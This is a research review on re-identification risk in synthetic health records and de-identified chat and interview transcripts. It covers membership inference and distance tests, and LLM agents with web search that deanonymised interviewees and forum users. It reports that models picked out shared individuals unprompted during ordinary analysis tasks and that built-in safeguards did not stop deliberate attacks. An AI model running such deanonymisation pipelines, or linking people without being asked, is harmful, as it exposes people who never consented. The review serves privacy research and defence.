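| Surrogate substitution | "My name is Helen Marsh. I was born in 1986 and I'm a school nurse. Alder Bridge only has the one school. My brother Paul has borrowed against his flat to cover his bets. This is the third time I've used this helpline." | Her wording, her job, the single school, her brother's debt and the number of times she has asked for help |
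| Rewriting | "I work in health care in a small town. Someone in my family has taken out a loan to pay for gambling. I've asked for help here before." | Her situation, in less detail and in different words |
| Full synthesis | "My dad plays online slots every night. Last month he sold his car and told us someone had stolen it. How do I get him to talk to someone?" | The kind of problem that people bring to the helpline |

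Surrogate substitution is the text equivalent of partially synthetic data. The software leaves in place everything it does not detect as an identifier, including the story about the flat, which Tom's friends might recognise even with his name changed.

Rewriting is more like recoding, because it replaces specific facts with broader ones. It can change every word and still produce one new transcript for each real one. *What is Synthetic Data?* illustrates the danger of this one-to-one match with a deliberately bad generator that adds ten years to the age in every real record. None of the resulting records is real, but anyone who knows the rule can recover every original record.

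Full synthesis corresponds to Rubin's proposal, and no released chat is meant to represent Marta's. But the model still has to learn from real chats what people tell the helpline. If Marta's was the only real chat to mention borrowing against a flat, and a generated chat mentions it too, someone who knows about Tom's loan could reasonably suspect that a person close to him had contacted the helpline.

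## How much re-identification risk has been measured in synthetic patient records?

Most published figures for re-identification risk in synthetic patient records are low, often well below the 0.09 threshold for clinical trial data. But the most common kind of test can miss obvious leaks, and a few patients can be almost completely exposed even when the average risk is low.

### How researchers test synthetic tables

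A tester usually needs three sets of records: the records used to train the generator, the synthetic records it produced, and records from similar patients that were kept out of training. Many tests also need a distance, d, between two records, such as the number of columns in which they differ. The review by Perkonoja and colleagues describes how researchers test for each kind of disclosure.

For identity disclosure, the tester finds the real record x that is nearest to each synthetic record x*, and counts a re-identification if the distance is within a chosen limit, t:

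min d(x, x*) ≤ t

If several real records are equally near, the tester treats the match as indeterminate. A low count means that few synthetic records closely resemble a real patient's record as a whole, but a synthetic record can still differ from a patient's in most columns and match in the two or three that an acquaintance would recognise.

For attribute disclosure, the attacker knows some of a patient's values, A, and uses the synthetic data to predict a hidden value, B, such as a diagnosis. The tester checks whether this probability is well above chance:

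P(B | A, synthetic data)

A good prediction is not always a leak. A child with measles is very likely unvaccinated, to take an example from a talk by the privacy researcher Lisa Pilgram, and anyone can guess this whether or not the child is in the data. An expert panel, whose recommendations appear in Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, therefore favours a comparison with people the generator never saw:

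excess risk = accuracy for training patients − accuracy for held-out patients

An excess near zero shows that this attacker learned no more about the people in the data than about similar people outside it. An attacker with a better prediction method might still learn more about the people in the data.

For membership disclosure, the usual test compares distances to training and held-out records. *ReMIA* (2026) gives one version, which starts from the distance to the closest record (DCR) in a dataset D:

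DCR(x, D) = min d(x, x′), over all records x′ in D

score = share of training records for which DCR(x, synthetic) < DCR(x, held-out)

If the generator has learned only general patterns, and the synthetic and held-out sets are the same size, the synthetic record should be the closer one about half the time. A score well above 50% suggests a leak, but a score of 50% shows only that the synthetic records are no closer overall. If a generator copied 10 of 10,000 training records exactly and leaked nothing about the rest, the score would be about 50.05%.

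Some studies train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, and treat re-identification risk as low if the classifier does little better than guessing. A generator that copied every real record would pass this test, because the classifier couldn't tell the copies from the originals. Perkonoja and colleagues point out that studies use the same kind of result as evidence of both realism and privacy, so it is often unclear which one they have measured.

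### Hospital and COVID-19 records

El Emam and colleagues designed a fuller test of identity disclosure that counts a match only if the attacker learns something from it. In their example, a population of eight includes one European and one North African, and both are in the real sample. The synthetic file has one record of each origin, so an attacker can link each record to a person. The North African earns $95,000 and the synthetic record gives $100,000, so the attacker learns roughly the right income. The European earns $70,000 but the synthetic record gives $110,000, which would mislead the attacker.

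For an attacker who starts with a record and looks for the person it describes, the model adds up the risk over all n real records and takes the average:

risk = (1/n) × Σ (1/F) × (1 + λ)/2 × I × R

F is the size of the matching group in the population, as before. I is 1 if at least one synthetic record matches the real one, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the attacker would learn something new, and 0 otherwise. A similar formula covers an attacker who starts with a person and looks for their record. The model uses the higher of the two results.

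The term λ allows for mistakes in the data and for matches that the attacker cannot confirm. El Emam and colleagues estimated it from past attacks, in which attackers could verify only 23% of suspected matches, and from an average error rate of 4.26% in health data:

λ = 0.23 × (1 − 0.0426)^k

Here k is the number of quasi-identifiers. When k is nine, λ is about 0.16 and (1 + λ)/2 is about 0.58, so the adjustment lowers the risk by roughly 42%. The 23% is uncertain, but omitting the adjustment would at most double the result.

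The rule for R has a larger effect on what the figure means. A matching category, such as a diagnosis, counts as new information only if fewer than half of the real patients have it. (The formal test is 1 − p > √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of real patients in that category, which simplifies to p < 0.5.) R becomes 1 when at least 5% of the sensitive columns meet this test, or about ten in a file of about 200 columns. A synthetic record that correctly revealed one patient's HIV diagnosis and nothing else would therefore add nothing to the measured risk.

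El Emam and colleagues applied the model to samples from two datasets and synthesised each with decision trees, one column at a time. They had the full datasets as well, so they could count F exactly:

| Dataset | Records in the sample | Risk in original data | Risk in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospital discharges, 2007 | 64,490 | 0.098 | 0.0197 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 20,045 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

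Synthesis reduced the risk about fivefold for the hospital data and fourfold for the COVID-19 data. The risk in the original hospital data was above the 0.09 threshold, and synthesis brought it well below. The risk in the COVID-19 data was already below the threshold before synthesis. The estimate for the original hospital data agrees with the result of a real attack, in which a researcher tried to match 81 people to the Washington records and correctly identified eight, a rate of 0.099. The estimate for the synthetic version has not been checked this way.

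Comparing the model's estimate of 0.0197 with the 0.09 threshold favors the synthetic data, because regulators apply the threshold to the most exposed record in a public file, while the model's estimate is an average. The average would also be 0.0197 if about 1,270 of the 64,490 patients had a risk of 1 and everyone else had none.

El Emam and colleagues concluded that synthetic data of this kind could be shared with limited controls. All three had ties to Replica Analytics, a company that El Emam co-founded and that took part in the work. They noted that their model covers only data with one record per person at a single point in time, and that they had not yet extended it to longitudinal data.

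### Records that follow patients over time

The developers of cLSTM, one of the four generators that can produce realistic hospital histories, used it on longitudinal records from people in Alberta, Canada, who had received morphine or oxycodone between 2012 and 2018. The records included prescriptions, laboratory tests, emergency visits and hospital stays. The measured re-identification risk was about 0.0015, some 60 times lower than the threshold.

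This figure assumes an attacker who knows four things about a patient: age, sex, whether they died, and whether they had ever been in hospital. The attacker doesn't know any dates or the order of any events, although the months of two hospital admissions can be enough to make a patient unique. The test therefore gives little information about the risk from a relative or former partner who remembers when someone was ill. The developers also cut off each history at 1,000 events, so the data omits part of the records of patients who used the most care.

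A newer study, *On the Trade-Off between Fidelity, Utility and Privacy of Synthetic Patient Data* (Adams, Birkenbihl and colleagues, 2024), tested a longitudinal dataset in more ways. The dataset held 239 variables collected over four years from 690 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers also used hospital discharge records from Texas and German records of patients with glioblastoma, a severe brain tumour. For comparison, they anonymised the same data conventionally, with a program that requires each person to share the same demographic details with at least nine others.

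The first test measured how often an attacker could single out one real patient by a combination of values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the risk for the Alzheimer's data was between 0.06 and 0.12 for every generator on which the attack worked, compared with 0.25 for conventional anonymisation. In the second test, an attacker tried to infer hidden values. The risk was below 0.2 for all the synthetic data but reached 0.8 for the conventionally anonymised Texas data. The synthetic data was safer in both tests, but the conventional program had changed little besides demographic details, and other columns can also identify people.

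Every singling-out score for the Texas and glioblastoma data was 0.00. Adams and colleagues marked these attacks as failed because neither they nor random guessing ever succeeded. A score of zero here could mean either that the data is safe or that the attack was too weak.

Few other longitudinal generators have been tested this much. Of the 36 studies that Perkonoja and colleagues reviewed, 19 examined privacy. Eleven tested for membership disclosure, nine for attribute disclosure and six for identity disclosure, and some tested for more than one. Most of the 36 generated a single synthetic dataset, so a good result could be due to chance.

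Longitudinal data also makes the tests easier to get wrong. If a table has one row per visit, the distance between two rows may reflect how much one patient changed between visits rather than how much two patients differ. Perkonoja and colleagues assume the studies used one row per patient, but the study reports don't include the data layout.

### Averages and outliers

The best-known criticism of synthetic data concerns unusual patients. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the original data. The attacker has the target's full record and similar records from other people, and knows how the generator works. With these, the attacker trains many copies of the generator, some with the target's record and some without, and then trains a classifier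 to tell their outputs apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the published synthetic data.

Guessing "present" every time would catch every real member, so the score subtracts false alarms:

advantage = P(guess "present" | present) − P(guess "present" | absent)

privacy gain = 1 − advantage

A gain of 1 means the synthetic data did not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means it revealed the person's presence as surely as the original data would have.

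Stadler and colleagues tried this on Texas hospital data, using 1,000 records at a time. Five patients chosen at random had gains close to 1. They also chose five outliers, such as patients with very large bills or unusually severe illness, and four of these had average gains below 0.8 with all three generators tested. At 0.8, an attacker who starts with even odds guesses correctly 60% of the time. For one outlier, a neural network generator called CTGAN gave a gain below 0.005, so the attacker was almost always right.

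An average over all 1,000 patients would hide this. The data holder also can't easily find the exposed patients in advance, because who was exposed depended on the generator and the data features the attacker examined.

Two generators used differential privacy with a strict epsilon (ε) of 0.1. Epsilon limits one person's influence on the output, and this setting should have guaranteed a gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five outliers had gains below 0.1. Stadler and colleagues traced this to the software, which took the range of each column directly from the real data. A patient with an exceptionally large bill widened the range, and this was visible in the synthetic data. After they corrected the problem, most outliers had the guaranteed protection.

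This was a demanding test of synthetic data because few real attackers have a target's complete record and thousands of similar ones, and because one patient probably has more influence on a file of 1,000 than on one of 64,490. Conventional anonymisation also protected three of the five outliers poorly, with gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. It protected the other two well, probably by deleting their records.

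Adams and colleagues repeated the attack on three outliers and three typical patients from each of their datasets. In the Texas data, the average gain for typical patients was again about 1, but outliers were less protected with some generators. In the glioblastoma data, outliers were no more exposed than typical patients. Gains in the Alzheimer's data averaged about 1 but varied widely from run to run, so some individuals may be at higher risk. Whether outliers are more exposed therefore depends on the dataset, and a data holder has to check.

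### The dispute over distance tests

Many software libraries and companies judge privacy by the distance to the closest record, according to *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). The measure is quick to calculate and requires no simulated attacker. *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* argues for tests of this kind because they need no assumptions about the data and work on any generator, even one whose inner workings are secret.

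*The DCR Delusion* (2025) reports that such tests consistently failed to detect leaks in data from several types of generator. In one case, the test missed values in the synthetic data that belonged to only one real person, because the other columns outweighed the few that identified that person.

Suppose a table has 50 columns and only one patient has a certain rare disease. A synthetic record includes the disease but differs from hers in 20 other columns. A held-out patient doesn't have the disease and differs from her in 15 columns in total. The held-out patient is closer, so the test finds no leak, although the synthetic file shows that someone with the disease was in the data. *The DCR Delusion* also found no clear relation between how far synthetic records were from the training data and how well membership inference attacks worked. If so, distance is unreliable even for choosing the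 safer of two generators.

Publishing test results can cause a leak. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attacker who can repeatedly query a tool that reports how many synthetic records exactly match real ones. The attacker adds a target's record to a synthetic file, and if the number of matches rises, the target was in the original data. An attacker who knows all but one of the target's values can try each possible value for the missing one until the number rises. This attack needs access to the tool as well as the data, so the data holder can prevent it by keeping the tool private.

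Some studies set privacy targets that any dataset would meet. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* lists a minimum distance of zero or more as a privacy target, but a distance can't be negative. The study also ran a membership inference attack, which did no better than chance.

*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tested synthetic data from wearable devices and health surveys, made with differential privacy at an ε of 10, a loose setting. An attacker who measured the distance to the closest synthetic record could not tell whether eight easily identifiable records had been in the original data. The paper took this as a sign that an ε of 5 would be fairly conservative. Distance can miss obvious leaks, so the failure of this attack is weak support for that conclusion.

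In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines tried stronger attacks. They recommend creating artificial records, called canaries, adding only some of them to the original data, and having the attacker guess from the synthetic data which ones were added. Attacks succeeded on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including the many that off-the-shelf tests had rated safe. Their post gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much risk those tests missed. They conclude that testing can establish only a minimum level of risk, while correctly implemented differential privacy sets a maximum.

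### What experts now recommend

Perkonoja and colleagues accept that people have misused distance measures, but they think the measures can still be useful if similarity is defined carefully to suit the data. The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed on ten recommendations after three rounds of voting, including that nobody should report privacy using similarity measures alone. Similarity can still form part of a test for membership or attribute disclosure.

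Several of the panel's recommendations concern what the attacker knows. Testers often compare whole records because they assume that an attacker who knows everything is the worst case. But in simulations by Pilgram and colleagues, including more columns lowered the measured membership risk on average. The panel therefore wants the data holder to choose and state the quasi-identifiers, as hospitals do for conventional anonymisation.

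The choice of targets can also make a membership test misleading. Testers often justify the test by saying that an attacker who finds someone in an HIV dataset could learn that the person has HIV. But they then draw all their targets from people with HIV, whose status the attacker would already know. To measure the harm they describe, they would have to include people without HIV. Similarly, a test on transcripts from a gambling helpline should include targets who have never contacted it.

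The panel would call the risk of attribute disclosure unacceptable only if predictions are highly accurate for patients in the data and much more accurate than for held-out patients. Pilgram and colleagues give an example using a measure where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 for people in the data and 0.6 for others suggests a leak. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by the same amount, but they don't meet the panel's standard because both are worse than guessing.

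The panel disagrees with Stadler and colleagues about method. It advises against testing only a preselected group of "vulnerable" records, because a patient with rare demographic details may have a common diagnosis, and someone who looks ordinary may be more exposed. The panel's advice is a reason to look for exposed people more widely, and does not cast doubt on the outliers that Stadler and colleagues found. Testing every record would find the maximum risk, but it would take a lot of computation because the Stadler attack requires training many generators for each target.

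Perkonoja and colleagues consider identity disclosure especially important to test, because an attacker who identifies someone's record also learns that the person was in the data and can read the rest of the record. The panel puts membership and attribute disclosure first, because it reasons that full synthesis breaks the link between a record and a person unless the generator has memorised its training data. It wants the same tests for data made with differential privacy, unless ε is close to zero. Published definitions of a small or acceptable ε range from 0.1 to almost 10.

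The panel could not agree on how much risk is acceptable. It was undecided on a proposed limit for membership disclosure and dropped its proposals for attribute disclosure for lack of evidence, so neither type of disclosure has an equivalent of the 0.09 threshold. El Emam was the panel's senior author, and Pilgram notes that a spin-off from their laboratory offers risk assessments of synthetic data, so they have a commercial interest in more testing. The framework applies only to tables with one row per person, so it excludes transcripts and hospital histories with a row for every visit.

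## How easily can people be identified in transcripts once names are removed?

Publishers of large chat datasets have mostly relied on software to remove names, addresses and similar details. Several studies from 2026 tested whether that is enough by trying to identify the speakers.

### What publishers removed, and what users agreed to

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations that visitors to a free website had with 25 language models. Visitors did not register, and they consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use. Zheng and colleagues made their "best efforts" to remove conversations containing personal data, but did not say what tool, if any, they used. They otherwise left the text raw, and kept unsafe conversations for safety researchers to study. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational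 Systems?* (2026) reports that each conversation also carries a flag for the redaction of personal information, which suggests that the publishers edited some conversations instead of removing them.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked for consent more explicitly for *WildChat*. They offered free access to ChatGPT in return for the conversations. Users first accepted an agreement, then clicked "OK" in a second window stating that their data might be published or shared. The researchers masked names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in at least ten languages. They used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, with the language software spaCy and their own rules.

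WildChat also gives each user's country, state and browser details, and a hash of their IP address (a code computed from the address). Zhao and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual user, but acknowledged that researchers could use the hash to link one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this with a later release, grouping 2.5 million conversations under 1.8 million hashed addresses. Such links are unreliable because IP addresses can change, sometimes in the middle of a conversation.

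*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the published datasets to an evaluation log. It contains almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, including 2 million tool calls and their outputs. The developers had installed a program that logs such sessions and had pushed the logs to public pages on GitHub. Baumann and colleagues followed WildChat's procedure, running Presidio and spaCy over every prompt and response. They then used the program TruffleHog to remove access keys and other credentials.

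The ethics statement does not mention removing names from tool outputs, which may include data about outsiders. The masking also does little to hide the developers, because their original logs are already public.

### Why counting similar records fails for text

None of the steps a hospital uses to assess re-identification risk works well for a transcript. The hospital lists the quasi-identifiers in its records, counts the records that share each combination of values, and estimates how many people in the population share that combination.

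Almost any remark in a transcript might be a quasi-identifier. Wen and Li (2026) point out in *AGENTDOXX* that masking software looks for fixed categories, but speakers often reveal who they are through ordinary phrasing, such as a description of their role combined with a project. Suppose a scientist says, "I record how bats behave around motorway bridges, and my group has just put all the calls online." The sentence contains no name or address to mask, but a web search could find the recordings and the people who published them.

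Even an opinion can identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe an interview in which a scientist explained a philosophy of research. Their software found nearly the same wording on a scholar's public profile. An analyst listing quasi-identifiers would probably not include views about research.

The second step fails because almost every conversation is unique. Suppose the holder reduced each chat to 30 yes/no details, which allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, a chat in a dataset of a million would have about a 0.1% chance of sharing its combination with another. In practice some combinations are more common than others, which makes matches more likely, but real conversations also contain many more than 30 details.

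If every record is unique, every group has one member, and both the average and the maximum risk are 1. The measure therefore gives the chat about bats the same risk as a request for a pancake recipe. Broader categories would create larger groups but would also remove most of what researchers want to read, as happens with side effects in a clinical trial.

Hospitals can correct for this by estimating how many people in the population match a unique record. A census shows how many men of a certain age live in a district, but transcripts can include details that no register covers, such as studying bats near motorways or having a brother who borrowed against his flat to cover his bets.

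The number of people who fit a description can also fall after a transcript is published. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, warns that some scientists will become identifiable only when the papers they described in interviews come out.

Without a usable count, researchers have measured the risk by trying to identify people in transcripts. Most have used an agent that can search the web.

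### Attacks on the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 creative professionals and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic's AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail.

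Li used a language model to find the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned at least one publication. A search-enabled agent then looked for publications matching each interview and rated its confidence in each match. It matched seven interviews with "very high" confidence. Li checked these matches by hand, comparing details such as methods, timelines and team make-up, and accepted six. The project in the seventh interview was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

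Finding the publication identifies the speaker if it has only one author, as with the theses discussed in some of the six interviews. If a paper has five authors and nothing else in the interview points to one of them, the risk of identification is 0.2, still more than twice the 0.09 threshold.

Ko and colleagues also linked six of the scientist interviews to individuals. Neither study disclosed identities, so the publications don't show whether these are the same six people.

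In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of these correct and rejected two because the interview contradicted the named person's academic profile. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no name. Safeguards built into the models did not prevent the attacks in these studies.

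Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li found 43 matches, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53.

| Study | Interviews attempted | What counted as a match | Matches | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | The publication described in the interview | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | A named person whose profile fitted | 9 | 27% |
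| Wen and Li | All 1,250 participants | The same person named in repeated searches | 43 | 3.4% |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 participants | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors | 53 | 4.2% |

The percentages differ mainly because the first two studies chose interviews in which success was likely. Li's six matches are 4.8% of all 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues' nine are 7.2%. The later studies also included many people whose work leaves less of a public record. Wen and Li confirmed a higher share of matches among scientists than among the other two groups, and only three of their matches were creative professionals.

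The counts of 43 and 53 probably differ largely because the studies accepted different results as matches. Wen and Li's first pass gave 124 confident results, but 60 had only found Anthropic's dataset online and three pointed to a business. They repeated the search up to four times for the interviews that led to a named person, and kept a match only if at least three searches named the same person, at least two of them with high confidence. Li and colleagues also counted cases that led to a small group. Tianshi Li, who wrote the first study, also worked on both of these, so the three counts are not fully independent.

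None of these studies confirmed a match with the person concerned. Repeating a search removes random errors, but an agent that misreads a transcript in the same way each time will keep naming the same wrong person. That person might then be blamed for someone else's remarks. The counts could also be too low, because a better agent might identify interviewees in cases where these agents refused or failed.

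The 3.4% match rate is an average, so it is not reassuring that it falls below the 0.09 threshold. If even one of the 43 matches is correct, the maximum risk is 1. The rate also applies only to a stranger who has nothing but the transcript and the web. A colleague who already knows about the project could recognise the speaker without an agent.

Identification could do real harm. According to Li, some scientists admitted they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and some implicitly criticized their colleagues. Others described uses of AI that might break institutional or journal rules.

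The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic suggesting that it withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. By Li's account, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts, but it had done nothing further by January 8, 2026.

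The interviewer had also told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Both statements can be true if participants understood that Anthropic would not name them but someone else might. Li notes that the full consent process is not public, so outsiders can't check whether participants understood this. Some participants also criticised colleagues, who had not consented.

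### Tests in which the researchers knew the answer

Lermen and colleagues also tested how often such agents are right, using accounts whose owners they already knew. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a search-enabled agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. It misidentified another 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision).

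A larger test did not use web search. Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The attack had four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each account and each LinkedIn profile revealed about its owner.
2. A program converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile.
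3. A language model chose the best of the 100 or decided that none fitted.
4. A stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score, so that the attacker could discard doubtful matches.

With the cut-off set for 99% precision, the attack found 45.1% of the targets. An older method found only 0.1% at the same precision. The older method compared 332 fixed attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones. A data holder who had assessed the Hacker News data with a fixed list of attributes, as a hospital would, might have concluded that it was safe.

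A larger pool of candidates gave little protection. When Lermen and colleagues increased the pool from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

These figures are probably too high for masked chats. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and every target in the larger test was among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues also left in the names of institutions and of people connected to the user, many of which masking software would remove.

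People are also easier to identify when more of their writing is available. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. One short chat should therefore be much harder to trace than a long history from the same person.

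Removing the code that links a person's chats may not stop someone from linking them again. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into two periods a year apart, then mixed the later halves with those of 5,000 other people. Their attack matched the two halves for about a third of the users, at 99% precision. The statisticians who cut the links between survey waves had the same problem with households. But the Reddit users had often written hundreds of comments, while WildChat averages about five conversations per IP address.

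### When nobody is trying to identify anyone

The formula for accidental recognition in patient data assumes that a researcher knows 150 people. A researcher who analyses transcripts with a search-enabled agent can find public information about far more.

Ko and colleagues tested whether models identify people without being asked. They gave each model two invented tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both, and an ordinary task, such as finding out whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 77% of the tests, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the researchers asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5's rate rose to 85%, so it was able to identify the person far more often than it did during ordinary tasks.

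An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rates on ordinary tasks to 7% for Claude 4.5, 5% for o4-mini and 0% for GPT-5. It also lowered the models' task completion rates by 5 to 10 percentage points. These models are no longer current, and real datasets are rarely as small or as neatly matched, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They still show that a contract forbidding researchers to attempt re-identification would not cover every way a name might turn up.

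Ko and colleagues also ran deliberate attacks on real data, including one on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and excluded those in which users had plainly identified themselves. A search-enabled agent named 10 people whose public records fitted the searches.

Another attack used ChatGPT conversations from Ko and colleagues' own group. From 1,916 sessions, a language model selected 30 that seemed relevant to privacy. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to a search-enabled agent together. The agent combined clues from several conversations:

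- Rough location and affiliation suggested a broad set of people.
- Role and research topic narrowed this to a specific group.
- Remarks about publications left a few candidates.
- The timing of events in the chats matched one candidate's public career history.

The agent named one person, who belonged to the group of at most 12 possible users. This is stronger evidence than the Interviewer matches, because an agent that was guessing would be very unlikely to name one of those 12. But the logs did not record who had written which session, so the check is stronger evidence that the agent found the right group than that it found the right person. Several of the 30 conversations may also have come from the same person, so the result doesn't give an identification rate of one in 30.

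## Does replacing identifying details with invented ones protect a transcript?

When masking software replaces names with labels such as "[name]" but misses one, readers can tell that the remaining name is real. Surrogate substitution should conceal such mistakes, because the missed name looks just like the invented ones around it. Researchers tested this idea, called "hiding in plain sight", on clinical notes more than a decade before anyone tried it on interviews about AI.

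### Hiding missed names among invented ones

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) ran a pilot on 31 notes from cancer doctors and 50 from family doctors. Software replaced the identifiers it found with realistic surrogates. A specialist in medical computing and two people trained to extract data from medical charts then tried to pick out the real identifiers that the software had missed. About 90% of these stayed hidden in notes with an average or large amount of personal information.

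The benefit comes from multiplying two small numbers:

share exposed = share the software misses × share of those that an attacker can pick out

Software that finds 94% of identifiers misses 6%. If readers can pick out a tenth of those, they expose 0.6% of all identifiers. On this basis, Carrell and colleagues estimated that existing software could become more than 99% effective.

The 90% figure doesn't show how much the readers differed. According to slides published by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, six of the 35 patient names in one set of notes were real. One reader made no guesses, while the other made 12 and found four of the six. The researchers had deliberately weakened the software for the test. Better software would leave fewer real names among more invented ones, which should make the real ones harder to find.

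Later attackers did better than the readers in the pilot. In one test, four readers searched 200 documents from two healthcare organisations and found 27% of the missed identifiers, although only 37% of their guesses were right. Readers from inside the organisation found 32% and outsiders found 22%.

A "parrot attack" imitates the hospital's method of finding identifiers. The attacker in this test had 800 released notes and marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of them, whether real or invented. The attacker then trained detection software on those notes, ran it on the other half, and looked for identifiers it had missed. Such software tends to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the hospital's software, so these were probably real ones that the hospital had failed to replace. The attack exposed 211 of 310 real identifiers, or 68%. The attacker also wrongly picked out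 191 invented ones, so just over half of the guesses were right.

| Attack | Missed identifiers picked out | All identifiers exposed if the software finds 94% | All identifiers exposed if the software finds 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the 2013 pilot | About 10% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Four readers, 200 documents | 27% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Parrot attack | 68% | 4.1% | 1.4% |

The 2014 collection of hospital notes has about 22 identifying details per note, so exposing 4.1% of them would reveal almost one per note, though many of these would be dates or doctors' names.

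Using the same surrogate for a name throughout a text makes it easier to follow, but also makes missed names easier to spot. If the software changes "Mr Smith" to "Mr Jones" nine times and misses him once, the remaining "Mr Smith" stands out. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) reports better protection from a method in which each surrogate depends on the one before it, so a name can change partway through. The text is less consistent, but a missed name is less conspicuous.

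All these experiments concern details that the software would have replaced if it had noticed them. They don't cover remarks like the scientist's about recording bats around motorway bridges, which the software would have left in even if it had noticed them.

### Interviews based on known people

To test a defence on remarks like that one, researchers need transcripts and the right answers. The Interviewer transcripts come without answers, since no participant has confirmed a match. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 invented interviews based on real people:

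1. They chose people who had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, where users say who they are, and had linked to pages about themselves.
2. A language model extracted facts about each person from those pages.
3. A language model used the facts to write an interview with eight questions about AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's. It described employers and publications instead of naming them.
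4. Two models looked for errors and exposed identifiers, and people reviewed every interview that either model flagged. The researchers also removed all personal names.

Thirty people tried to tell 50 real interviews from 50 invented ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The invented interviews sound real, but they may reveal more than real ones do, because the model was instructed to include as many of the person's details as it naturally could.

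Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of model and settings, 11 of which could search the web, with results from r/IAmA blocked. The best five combinations each identified 47–48% of the 822 people. Three models identified 15–28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training, so removing someone's pages from search results would not fully protect that person.

A response counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in its list of candidates, and most of the names on those lists were wrong. But for the six strongest combinations with web search, 89–97% of the candidates that the models marked as high-confidence were right. An attacker with a large dataset could discard the candidates with lower confidence.

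For the tests of defences, Wen and Li used 12 of the combinations and 143 interviews that at least one of them had identified:

| Defence | Characters changed | Mean share identified | Share identified by the most successful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
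| Replacing personal facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Substitution more than halved the mean share of interviewees that attackers identified. But at least one attacker still identified 99 of the 143 interviewees, or 69%. The mean overstates how well the defences work because it includes weak attackers, such as an older model without web search that identified only 11% of the interviewees even from unaltered interviews. A real attacker would choose a strong model or try several.

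The 85.3% for masking is the result for one model, Kimi K3. Wen and Li give the same figure for all 12 attackers combined, which would mean that no other attacker succeeded where Kimi K3 failed. The true combined figure may well be higher.

The test also gave substitution an advantage it would not have in practice. The program that inserted the false facts could look for each person's true facts one by one because it had a list of them, which a company preparing real transcripts for release would not have.

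### Why false details did not mislead the attackers

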